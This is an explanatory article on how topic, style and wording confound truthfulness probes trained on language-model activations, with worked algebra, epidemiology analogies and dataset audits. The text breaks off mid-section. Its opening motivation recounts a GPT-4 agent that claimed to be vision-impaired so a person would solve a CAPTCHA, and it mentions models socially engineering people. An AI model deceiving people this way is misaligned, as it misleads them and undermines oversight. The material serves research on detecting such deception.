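# Separating truth from topic and style when training truthfulness probes

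## How a truthfulness probe works and how a confound enters it

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train the probe on a few hundred or a few thousand statements whose truth they already know, hoping it will also work on statements nobody has checked. If the false statements in the training set are longer than the true ones, or come from a different source, the probe can score very well by detecting length or source, and may then fail on new statements. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding, and many, but not all, of the methods they have developed for it over decades also apply to probes.

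People want truthfulness probes because a language model's output may not match its internal state. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that claimed to be vision-impaired to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Just before making the claim, the agent had written in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot. The person saw only the claim, but a classifier with access to the activations might have flagged it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same motive and cites newer cases, including models that socially engineer real people.

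Probing was in use before researchers applied it to truth. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) looked for a truth direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) then trained a small neural network on activations from labelled statements in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, and Marks and Tegmark used a single direction instead.

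A language model's activations can hold information about truth because training rewards the model for predicting the next word, and truth helps with that. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a text containing "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably go on to call this a misconception of the past, while a text with the correct sentence will more likely move on to other planets. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts. After much longer training, it came to separate true from false along a line, and its predictions improved. A truth direction can arise this way, though large models may also form one in other ways.

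### From labelled statements to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token position has an activation, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and whoever trains a probe must choose which ones to use.

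Most researchers use the activations at the last token. In these models each position draws only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last position can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark use the full stop at the end. When they tried the last word instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes came from the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. A careless choice of token can therefore introduce a confound. The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about cities from early layers onward, but could do so for arithmetic only in much deeper layers.

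After choosing the token and layer, the researcher runs every labelled statement through the model, records one activation x per statement, and subtracts the average activation from each. The researcher then finds a direction w, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe's score for a statement is w·x, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A score above zero counts as "true".

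There are two common ways to get w. The simpler one, the difference of class means, requires no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true statements, and Marks and Tegmark call the result a mass-mean probe. The other, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability, p(true) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), and searches for the w that makes the known labels most probable.

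With 4,096 numbers per statement, some direction will perfectly separate almost any few hundred statements by label, even if the labels are random. A good score on the training statements is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on others, so researchers test it on statements left out of training.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) shows that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 5, 3 and 1, and three false ones score 4, 0 and −2. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible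 pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes very well but has them the wrong way round. AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, so unlike accuracy, it is not affected by the choice of cut-off.

### What a correlated style does to the direction

A model with two variables is enough to show how a confound gets in. Give every statement a truth label y, +1 for true and −1 for false, and a style s, also +1 or −1. Style can stand for anything that comes in two kinds, such as long and short. Half the statements are true, half have style +1, and the correlation between y and s is r. Style then agrees with truth in a share (1 + r)/2 of the statements, so r = 0.6 means agreement in 80% of them. Let the activation be

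x = a·y + b·s + noise

where a is the vector by which truth moves the activation and b the vector by which style moves it. Assume that a and b are perpendicular and that the noise averages out to zero whatever the label and style.

Now take the mean over the true statements. There y is 1 and s averages r, so the mean is a + r·b. Over the false statements it is −(a + r·b). The difference is 2(a + r·b), and since a factor of 2 changes no ranking, the difference-of-means direction is

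w = a + r·b.

Training has recovered a plus a share of b, and that share equals the correlation in the training data. The share doesn't depend on the number of statements, so a larger dataset written in the same way gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong direction.

Next take a test set in which truth and style correlate at some other value r'. By the same reasoning its class means lie at ±(a + r'·b). Along w they stand apart by

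2(a + r·b)·(a + r'·b) = 2(|a|² + r·r'·|b|²),

the cross terms dropping out because a and b are perpendicular. Truth contributes |a|², whatever the test set. Style contributes the rest, and it can help or hurt.

Suppose style moves the activation twice as far as truth does (|b| = 2|a|) and r = 0.6. The gap is then 1 + 2.4·r' in units of 2|a|². The last two columns of this table ignore noise.

| Correlation in the test set (r') | Gap between class means | AUROC | Accuracy, cut-off at zero |
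|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.44 | 0.96 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| −0.6 | −0.44 | 0.36 | 20% |
| −1 | −1.4 | 0 | 0% |

The top row shows the result a researcher gets by holding back a fifth of the dataset for testing. The held-back statements have the same authors and habits of wording as the training statements, so r' equals r, and style accounts for 1.44 of the 2.44. The confound therefore makes the probe look better on this test than it could using truth alone.

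In the third row the probe is inverted, meaning that on average it scores false statements above true ones. This happens when r' is below −|a|²/(r·|b|²), which is about −0.42 here. If style moves the activation less than truth does, no test set of this kind can invert the probe, however confounded the training data is. So the absence of inversion is weak evidence that a probe is free of the confound.

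Ignoring noise, and in units of |a|², a single statement's score is y + 2.4·s. The style term is always larger than the truth term, so with the cut-off at zero the probe classifies each statement by its style alone, and the accuracies in the table are the shares of statements in which style agrees with truth. The scores still carry information about truth. In style +1, a true statement scores 3.4 and a false one 1.4. In style −1, the scores are −1.4 and −3.4. True statements therefore score higher than false ones within each style, which is why the AUROC at r' = 0 is 0.75 even though the accuracy is 50%.

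The same problem can arise in classifiers other than language-model probes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyzes a similar two-feature case for classifiers in general, where flipping the sign of the misleading feature can reduce the safety margin from about 1 to about −1.

Logistic regression copes better, up to a point. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, logistic regression arrives at the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within a class in each direction. Within the true statements style still varies, since a fifth of them have the "wrong" one. That makes Σ large along b, and its inverse shrinks the weight on b accordingly. If the noise has standard deviation |a| in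 every direction, the weight drops from 0.6 to about 0.17, and the gap at r' = −0.6 is positive again, at about 0.6. (The classes in the two-variable model are not quite Gaussian, so for logistic regression these figures are approximate.)

The correction depends, though, on exceptions such as true statements in the "false" style. These become rarer as r approaches 1, and at r = 1 there are none. Truth and style are then aliased, meaning they agree on every training statement, and both methods return a + b.

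A classifier may rely on style even when truth alone is enough to separate the training examples. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) study a probe for a concept whose own features are enough to classify every training example correctly. They prove that a classifier that maximises its margin will still put weight on a correlated feature if that feature lines up with the labels among the examples closest to the boundary. Logistic regression on separable data tends towards this classifier if trained long enough.

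Without the assumption that a and b are perpendicular, the gap for a difference-of-means probe has an extra term, (r + r')·(a·b). Even if the training data are perfectly balanced (r = 0), r'·(a·b) remains, so the score still varies with style. Logistic regression tends to tilt w away from b, which makes the score less sensitive to style. Marks and Tegmark count this tilt as a fault, because the tilted direction is no longer the one along which the model represents truth. Which method is preferable probably depends on whether the goal is to detect truth or to describe how the model represents it.

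Real probes do invert. Poulis and colleagues trained logistic probes on plain statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. The likely cause of the inversion is a feature Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, which makes a plain statement pairing them true and a negated one false, so r is 1 in training and −1 in the test.

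Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation follows a direction that flips with negation and how much follows one that does not. At layer 7 the figures were about 0.38 and 0.1, a ratio of nearly four to one, which is roughly the ratio of |b|² to |a|² in the worked example.

"Surface features" seems the wrong name for what the early layers capture in this case, since nobody can tell from the letters that Paris goes with France. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports this with a linear classifier that saw only the wording of the city statements and stayed at chance on their negations, with 47% accuracy. Detecting a confound can take as much knowledge of the world as judging truth.

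Comparisons of numbers are a cruder example. A statement like "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" is true when the larger number comes first, and a statement with "smaller" is true when the larger number comes second. *How High Is 0.6?* reports an accuracy of exactly 0 for the wording-only classifier when it is trained on "larger" and tested on "smaller". The published mass-mean probe got 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on the larger Llama-2-70B. With r = 1 and r' = −1, the gap is proportional to |a|² − |b|². Taken at face value, these results mean that the order of the numbers dominated the direction in the smaller model, while the contributions of truth and order roughly cancelled in the larger one.

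The correlations need not be this extreme to invert a probe. For Llama-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark report that the probability the model assigns to a statement correlates with truth at 0.85 for the plain city statements and at −0.63 for the negated ones. If text probability is the style feature and has a similar spread in both sets, it needs to move the activation only about 1.4 times as far as truth does to invert a difference-of-means probe.

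More often, the score just falls on other datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It reached 82% accuracy there and averaged 54% on eight other datasets. The drop could come from a style correlation that doesn't hold outside TruthfulQA, or from a truth direction that differs between datasets.

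### The epidemiologists' vocabulary

In medicine, a confounder is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) uses the example of smoking and life expectancy. Occupation affects both how likely people are to smoke and how long they live, so a raw comparison of smokers with non-smokers mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of occupation.

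For a probe, the common cause is usually the way someone wrote the dataset. Azaria and Mitchell got their science statements by asking ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. The second request made the statements false, and it may also have affected their wording. von Klinski and colleagues point to a starker case in the training data of several earlier lie detectors. There, the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, is enough to predict the label, because the dishonest answers come with an instruction to be dishonest.

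In a causal diagram of this confound, arrows run from the dataset's author to the label and the style, and from the label and the style to the activation. The label is then associated with the activation through the author and the style, a path that doesn't involve truth. Holding the style fixed blocks this path. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods, including matching, stratification and regression adjustment.

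The table below translates the most important terms. Its kidney-stone figures come from *Causal Confirmation Measures*, and its vaccine example comes from *Spotlight influenza*, a Finnish study of elderly people. The example for overlap, which epidemiologists also call positivity, comes from *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*.

| Term | Medical example | Counterpart for a probe |
|---|---|---|
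| Confounding | Occupation affects both smoking and life expectancy | The way someone wrote the dataset affects both which statements are false and how they read |
| Matching | Compare each smoker with a non-smoker in the same occupation | Compare each true statement with a false one of the same topic, template and length |
| Stratification | One kidney-stone treatment succeeds more often overall (83% against 78%), yet the other does better on small stones and also on large ones | Score the probe separately on plain and on negated statements, or topic by topic |
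| Negative control | See whether flu vaccination goes with fewer hospital stays for respiratory infection outside the flu season, when the vaccine should make no difference | Score the probe on text that varies in style but is neither true nor false |
| Overlap | People born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy, so for them there is nothing to compare | Each stratum needs both true and false statements; if every false one follows an instruction to lie and no true one does, no stratum has both |

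The kidney-stone reversal closely resembles the inverted probe. According to *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, the reversal happens because stone size is more strongly related to success (88% for one size, 72% for the other) than treatment choice is. Similarly, a probe inverts only when style contributes more than truth does.

The analogy with epidemiology fails in two ways. First, an epidemiologist wants to estimate a number, such as the years of life that smoking takes, and adjustment can remove the bias that confounding introduces. A probe has to classify the next statement correctly, and an unbiased average over the training data does little to ensure that. Second, removing the bias may not even be necessary. Someone who will only use the probe on text with the same link between style and truth benefits from r = 0.6. Churilov and colleagues make a similar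 distinction in medicine, arguing that confounding is a causal concept and doesn't apply to a mere association. Likewise, reliance on style becomes a defect in a probe only when someone claims that the probe tracks truth, or uses it where r' is different. A diagnostic test would be a better medical comparison than a drug trial.

The other difference is that researchers cannot change whether a statement is true while holding everything else fixed. One can at least imagine the same person with and without cigarettes, and for many treatments a trial can assign people at random. To make "The city of Paris is in France" false, a researcher would have to change either the words or the world. Replacing "France" with "Poland" changes the tokens, which changes the activations for reasons other than truth. Changing the world would not affect a model whose training is over. Every contrast between true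 and false is therefore also a contrast between two texts or two states of the world. Kumar and colleagues raise a related problem with removing unwanted concepts from text, which is that for most concepts, nobody knows which change to the input would alter only that concept.

Whoever writes a dataset can often assign the style of each statement, whereas epidemiologists cannot assign people to occupations. For example, the writer can put every statement into both styles, so that the correlation r between style and truth is 0. Negation takes more care, because adding "not" to a true statement such as "Paris is in France" makes it false. To vary negation and keep the truth value, the writer also has to change the country.

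## Choosing the target and listing its possible confounds

The writer of a dataset has to decide what the label "true" will mean before choosing which styles go with which statements. The label has at least five meanings in published probes, and a property that confounds one meaning can be a legitimate part of another.

### Five meanings of "true"

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) includes the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false because Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau, as anyone can check on a map. Marks and Tegmark used this kind of label, which records whether a statement is true of the world.

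A researcher can instead ask the model which country Bissau is in and label its answer, rather than a statement someone else supplied, as correct or incorrect.

von Klinski and colleagues want to know whether a reply contradicts the model's "default belief". They define this as the stance that the ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they check it by sampling five replies to each question. A model that plays a conspiracy theorist and denies the Moon landing is lying by this definition, even though the denial fits the role. Their reason is practical: the user reads the same falsehood either way.

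Another possible label is the model's judgement of its own answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, has the model answer a question, then asks whether it believes the answer is correct and records the probability of "Yes". In Lu's example, the model multiplies 14 by 14, gets 197 (the right answer is 196) and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86.

Finally, a statement may be neither true nor false for the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write K for everything the model has learned. A statement φ is true for the model if its probability, P(φ | K), reaches a threshold ζ, false if the probability of its negation, P(¬φ | K), reaches a threshold ξ, and neither if both probabilities fall short. If the training data never mentioned Bissau, the statement about Congo is neither true nor false for the model.

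The table applies the five meanings to the Bissau statement for three hypothetical models.

| Target | Model A learned the right country | Model B learned "Congo" from a mistaken text | Model C never met the name and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth about the world | False | False | False |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | Correct | Incorrect | Probably incorrect |
| Would the default assistant assert the statement? | No | Yes | No consistent stance |
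| The model's judgement of its own answer | Endorsed | Endorsed | Rejected, if the model is well calibrated |
| Support in what the model has learned | False | True | Neither |

For "Paris is in France", nearly every model would get a favourable label in every row. The five targets therefore give nearly identical labels on a dataset of easy facts, so a high score doesn't show which one the probe learned. Obscure facts cause a different problem. Nothing in the activations of models B and C marks the Bissau statement as false, so a probe trained on world truth can fit such items only by using something else, such as their wording.

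*Not One Belief* (2026) gives a case where the targets differ. The paper trained a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it to the same questions after the user had replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score changed with the answer the model kept, although the facts had not changed, so the score does not depend only on truth about the world.

Sometimes a probe's name doesn't match the label it was trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the label for some deception probes is "the instruction was deceptive". It also notes that a probe fitted only on truthful contexts cannot distinguish the correct answer from the model's output, because the two are the same in those contexts. Anyone judging a published probe should start by checking the rule that assigned the labels.

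A disagreement between a probe and the model's output may reflect uncertainty in one of them rather than hidden knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on three datasets, using the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was uncertain. Only one dataset had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

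### What happens when the definition changes

A probe with two classes must assign statements that are neither true nor false to one of them. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice affects the probe. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, which included false statements, fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), claims about invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and random noise. Then they relabelled one of these groups as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its classifications changed.

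Across sixteen models, relabelling the invented names changed 4.8% of the verdicts on cities, 12.2% on medicines and 40.6% on word definitions. Relabelling the fiction never changed more than 8.2%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the results differ between versions of the study. In the first version, about a third of the verdicts on word definitions went from true to not true. In a revised version with 21 models, retrained probes almost always rejected less than 10% of the statements they had accepted before. Invented names still tended to change the probe's verdicts at least as much as fiction did.

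Distance probably explains this. For cities, the activations of invented-name statements were close to those of true ones (0.58 on the study's measure, against 0.40 between true and false), while those of fiction were at 2.28. Moving a group so close to the true statements into the other class shifts the boundary between true and false more than moving a distant cluster, which leaves it mostly unchanged. So it makes sense to decide how to label unfamiliar claims before training, or to leave them out and report the probe's scores on them separately.

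### A list of candidate confounds

Once the target is fixed, the next step is to list everything else that might differ between the classes. Each row below gives one way such a difference can arise.

| Group | Candidate | How it becomes associated with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and entity | Subject area | True statements come from an atlas, false ones from a list of health myths |
| Topic and entity | Fame of the subject | Models answer more questions correctly about famous people |
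| Form | Template | Many questions contain a false premise, so the right answer is usually "no" |
| Form | Negation | The writer makes falsehoods by adding "not" to true sentences |
| Form | Length and hedging | Accurate statements need qualifiers such as "in most adults" |
| Source | Human or machine author | People wrote the true sentences and a language model wrote the false ones |
| Likelihood and familiarity | Probability of the text | Training text repeats a fact more often than any one error about it |
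| Likelihood and familiarity | Familiarity of names | The writer makes falsehoods by swapping in random, mostly obscure names |
| Context | Instructions | Every false reply follows an instruction to lie |
| Context | Persona | Every false reply comes from a character who holds false beliefs |
| Context | Prescribed answer | The prompt dictates the false replies but not the true ones |

Which confounds matter depends on the target. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the subjects of factual questions into three bins by their Wikipedia page views. Llama-3-8B answered 5% of the questions correctly in the least popular bin and 52% in the most popular one. A probe for whether the model's answers are correct could therefore do well by detecting the subject's fame. If the target is instead whether supplied statements are true, the writer can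 remove this confound by writing one true and one false statement about each subject.

Properties of the question can also predict the label. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the Alpaca model's activations as it read TruthfulQA questions, before it wrote any answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%, better than guessing. Since there was no answer to read yet, they were probably detecting the question's style or a false premise in it. Topic can't be the whole explanation, because the probes beat guessing within all but one of the six largest categories.

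Likelihood is a possible confound. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficially rewording statements made their truth harder to detect from the model's activations, and that this effect grew as the reworded statements became less probable under the model. This held across probing methods, datasets and models. The result could mean that the probes were partly detecting likelihood, or that the model's encoding of truth depends on familiar phrasing.

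A change of format may do less harm. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. The scores shifted by a constant, but the direction still worked. Such a shift would make a fixed cut-off fail but leave the AUROC within each format unchanged.

### How truth gets into the activations

Some confounds may come from the model's own training, and a clean probe dataset won't entirely remove those. Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn truthful "personas" from internet text, where reliable sources share features such as a formal style. Recognising these sources helps a model predict text, and its activations then separate true from false because they separate reliable sources from unreliable ones.

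To test this, they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic equations written by four simulated agents. In one version, two agents used the correct meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and the other two at most 20%. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no reliable group to recognise. The probes were more accurate on operators they had not seen in training when a reliable group existed. If large models work the same way, a truth direction partly represents whether a statement comes from a reliable source.

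Ravfogel and colleagues accept that models may pick up such personas from vocabulary, for example encyclopedic prose as opposed to casual posts. They argue that with enough training a model also acquires a truth dimension that does not depend on wording, and that this one emerges more slowly. In their toy data, each sequence contains two facts. Both are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise the model sees random attributes in both. Recognising which kind of sequence it is lowers the model's loss on the second fact by up to

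H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Even at 0.99 the truth direction formed, abruptly, after about 7,500 training batches, against fewer than 1,000 for memorising the facts.

Some evidence from real text supports the premise that falsehoods cluster. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods occurred independently.

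The toy data have no styles, though. The experiment shows that a truth direction can form without style, but it can't show that a large model learns style first, or that the later direction replaces the earlier one. "Truth" in the toy data also means the attribute that appears most often with a subject, so the true attribute is always the most likely one.

Cheang and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, regardless of whether the result is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", by much the same process that produces correct answers. This is the same "close association" that inverted the early-layer probes on negated statements, but here it causes errors in sentences without negation.

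They separated such errors from ordinary guesses by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how far the model's output shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a learned association. By this test, 1,406 of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors came from associations. They then trained separate probes to tell each type of error from correct answers.

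| Predictor (AUROC, Llama-3-8B) | Errors from associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The right-hand column shows how well a "truthfulness" probe can score when it mostly detects recall. But 0.69 is still above chance (0.5), so among answers that rest on recall, the activations hold some information about correctness that neither popularity nor probability provides. Recall seems to explain most of these results, but it doesn't explain all of them.

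### Deciding what to adjust for

For most datasets, the causal diagram needs three more variables besides author, label, style and activation: the subject's familiarity, the claim's likelihood, and whether the item passes the researcher's filters. Familiarity influences both the activation and whether the model answers correctly. Truth influences how often a claim recurs in training text, which affects the claim's likelihood and, through it, the activation. Both truth and familiarity can influence whether an item passes the filters.

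The diagram groups the candidate confounds by how they are linked to truth. Topic, template, negation, length, authorship and instructions are linked to it through the dataset writer's choices, so a researcher should adjust for them. A researcher should also adjust for familiarity when the target is the correctness of the model's answers, because familiarity then affects both the label and the activation.

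Likelihood is harder to handle, because it is linked to truth partly through what the model has learned. Similarly, someone estimating the total effect of salt on strokes should not hold blood pressure fixed, because salt causes strokes partly by raising it. Adjusting for a step in the mechanism, known as over-adjustment, removes part of the effect being estimated.

The loss from adjustment can be large. For plain city statements, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and text probability, so probability linearly accounts for 0.85², or 72%, of the variance in the truth label. Full adjustment for probability leaves a linear probe the other 28%. We can't tell from the correlation whether the 72% was a nuisance or reflected the model's knowledge.

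Whether likelihood counts as a confound should depend on the probe's intended use. A probe that screens ordinary answers for mistakes can reasonably use likelihood. A probe meant to catch popular misconceptions, or falsehoods that a role or prompt has made likely, has to work when likelihood doesn't help. Von Klinski and colleagues count likelihood as a confound in that setting. Recall is a similar case, because it helps produce both a model's correct answers and some of its wrong ones.

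Filtering can create a confound in a balanced dataset. Suppose a researcher has 100 statements of each kind: familiar and true, familiar and false, unfamiliar and true, unfamiliar and false. The model classifies all the familiar ones correctly but labels 80% of the unfamiliar ones true, whether or not they are. The researcher keeps only the statements the model classifies correctly. That leaves 180 true statements, of which 56% are familiar, and 120 false ones, of which 83% are familiar, so familiarity now predicts falsehood.

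Such filters are common, often for good reasons. von Klinski and colleagues drop every question on which the default assistant gets the facts wrong, because they want to detect falsehoods that contradict information demonstrably available to the model. World truth and default belief therefore agree on every remaining question, so they cannot tell from their data which of the two a probe tracks. Lu keeps only questions that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and only judgements where the probability of "Yes" is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Lu therefore limits the conclusions to that subset and makes no claim about how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in general.

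After filtering, a researcher can check for the damage by counting the dropped items separately for each label and each candidate confound. In the example above, the filter removed 20 unfamiliar true statements and 80 unfamiliar false ones.

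## Measuring how well wording alone predicts the label

Some possible confounds, such as length, negation and hedging, are visible in the text, so a researcher can measure them before running the language model. The researcher trains a small classifier to predict the labels from simple features of the text, and its score is the wording-only baseline. In the two-variable model of truth and style, an accuracy of 69% from style alone corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.38. The baseline doesn't measure how strongly style affects the activations, so it shows how much a probe could gain from the wording, which may be more than a particular probe does gain.

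### Running the audit

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, use a procedure that suits most datasets in which each question has a true and a false answer:

1. Compute a few features of each answer from its text. Choose features that cannot by themselves settle whether the answer is true.
2. Rescale every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label.
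3. Divide the questions into five groups, or folds. Train on four and score the fifth, and rotate until every answer has a score. Keep both answers to a question in the same fold.
4. Compute the AUROC, then put an interval around it by redrawing questions at random, with replacement, a thousand times or more.
5. Swap the labels at random within pairs and repeat the audit, to see what scores luck produces.

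The folds matter because two answers to one question usually share words. If a word-based classifier has trained on a true answer about Napoleon, it will tend to score the false answer to the same question too high, which makes the baseline look weaker than it is. Near-duplicates with the same label make it look stronger. The two answers are also not independent, so the interval in step 4 comes from resampling whole questions.

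Chance affects AUROC more in small datasets. The AUROCs from swapped labels had a standard deviation of 0.017 with 1,580 answers and 0.046 with 277 texts, so a baseline of 0.55 on the smaller dataset could easily be due to chance.

AUROC is a better measure than accuracy when the classes are unequal in size. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz with one right answer in four, the classifier was 75% accurate, the same as calling every answer wrong, and its AUROC was only 0.54.

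### Six features on TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues audited the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions. Their six features are:

- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- the number of negation words
- the number of hedges, such as "probably", per word
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the number of different words divided by the total number

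The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUROC of 0.715 (95% interval 0.688 to 0.738) without access to the questions. None of 10,000 random label swaps produced a result as good.

Most of this predictive power comes from negation. The AUROC falls to 0.592 without the two negation features, but only to 0.707 without hedging and 0.674 without the last three features. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. True answers are only slightly longer, averaging 9.4 words compared with 8.6 for false ones.

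Namjoo and colleagues caution against treating the negation result as a simple flaw, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and a negative answer is often right. For example, the correct answer to "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is "No". They still argue that wording shouldn't predict the label this well in a general test of truthfulness, and they prune the dataset to reduce the problem.

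The apt negatives are a problem for probe training, whatever their origin. In most text, a statement isn't more likely to be true because it contains "no". A probe that learned to rely on negation from TruthfulQA will lose that advantage on other datasets, which may partly explain why the TruthfulQA probe of Liu, Chen and colleagues did so much worse on them.

### Stronger and weaker leaks

Wording alone predicts the label far better in HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones, than in TruthfulQA. The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973, because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the word count and the two other features in its group, the AUROC is 0.544. Benchmarks that reuse examples from another dataset can have the same problem. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and the audit gives an AUROC of 0.971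 on those.

MedHallu pairs the conclusions of medical studies with false versions written by a language model. The six features reach an AUROC of 0.821 on it, compared with 0.710 for word count alone, so the false versions differ from the real ones in more than length. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the same features reach only 0.578.

Answer length can predict the label even when nobody wrote the false answers on purpose. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets and used another model to grade the answers. Length alone detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, since wrong answers tended to be longer. The paper suggests that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. If so, length is partly a consequence of the error, and rewriting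 the questions won't remove the correlation.

The same paper tested EigenScore, a detector that measures how much a model's internal states vary across several sampled answers. Its scores correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. It detected errors better than length did on Llama (0.75 against 0.67), but no better on Mistral.

Marks and Tegmark's datasets are generally much cleaner. *How High Is 0.6?* trained text classifiers on n-grams (short runs of letters or words) and measured their accuracy on held-out statements from the same dataset.

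| Dataset | Wording-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.46 and 0.45 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" or by "or" | 0.56 and 0.53 |
| Companies | 0.53 |
| Assorted facts (counterfact) | 0.53 |
| Spanish–English translations, plain and negated | 0.65 and 0.49 |
| Common claims | 0.62 |
| "Larger than" | 0.99 |
| "Smaller than" | 0.97 |

Chance is about 0.50. The figure for plain translations is imprecise, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.76, but the figure for common claims is clearly above chance.

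The two number datasets are a special case, because a classifier can do well by learning which number words tend to come first in true statements and which tend to come last. The high baseline therefore doesn't mean that the true and false statements differ in style. Even so, a simple text classifier could do as well as a probe that reaches 99% accuracy on one of these datasets.

A baseline near chance doesn't show that a dataset is free of confounds either. Wording doesn't predict the labels of the city statements, but the early-layer probes trained on them probably relied on the close association between city and country. An audit of the answers alone can also miss cues that depend on the question. For example, if true answers repeat more of the question's words than false ones do, none of the six features will capture that difference.

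### How much of the remaining room a probe fills

A probe's score is easier to judge next to the baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* calls the distance from the baseline to the best achievable score the headroom, and computes the share of it that the probe recovers:

share = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

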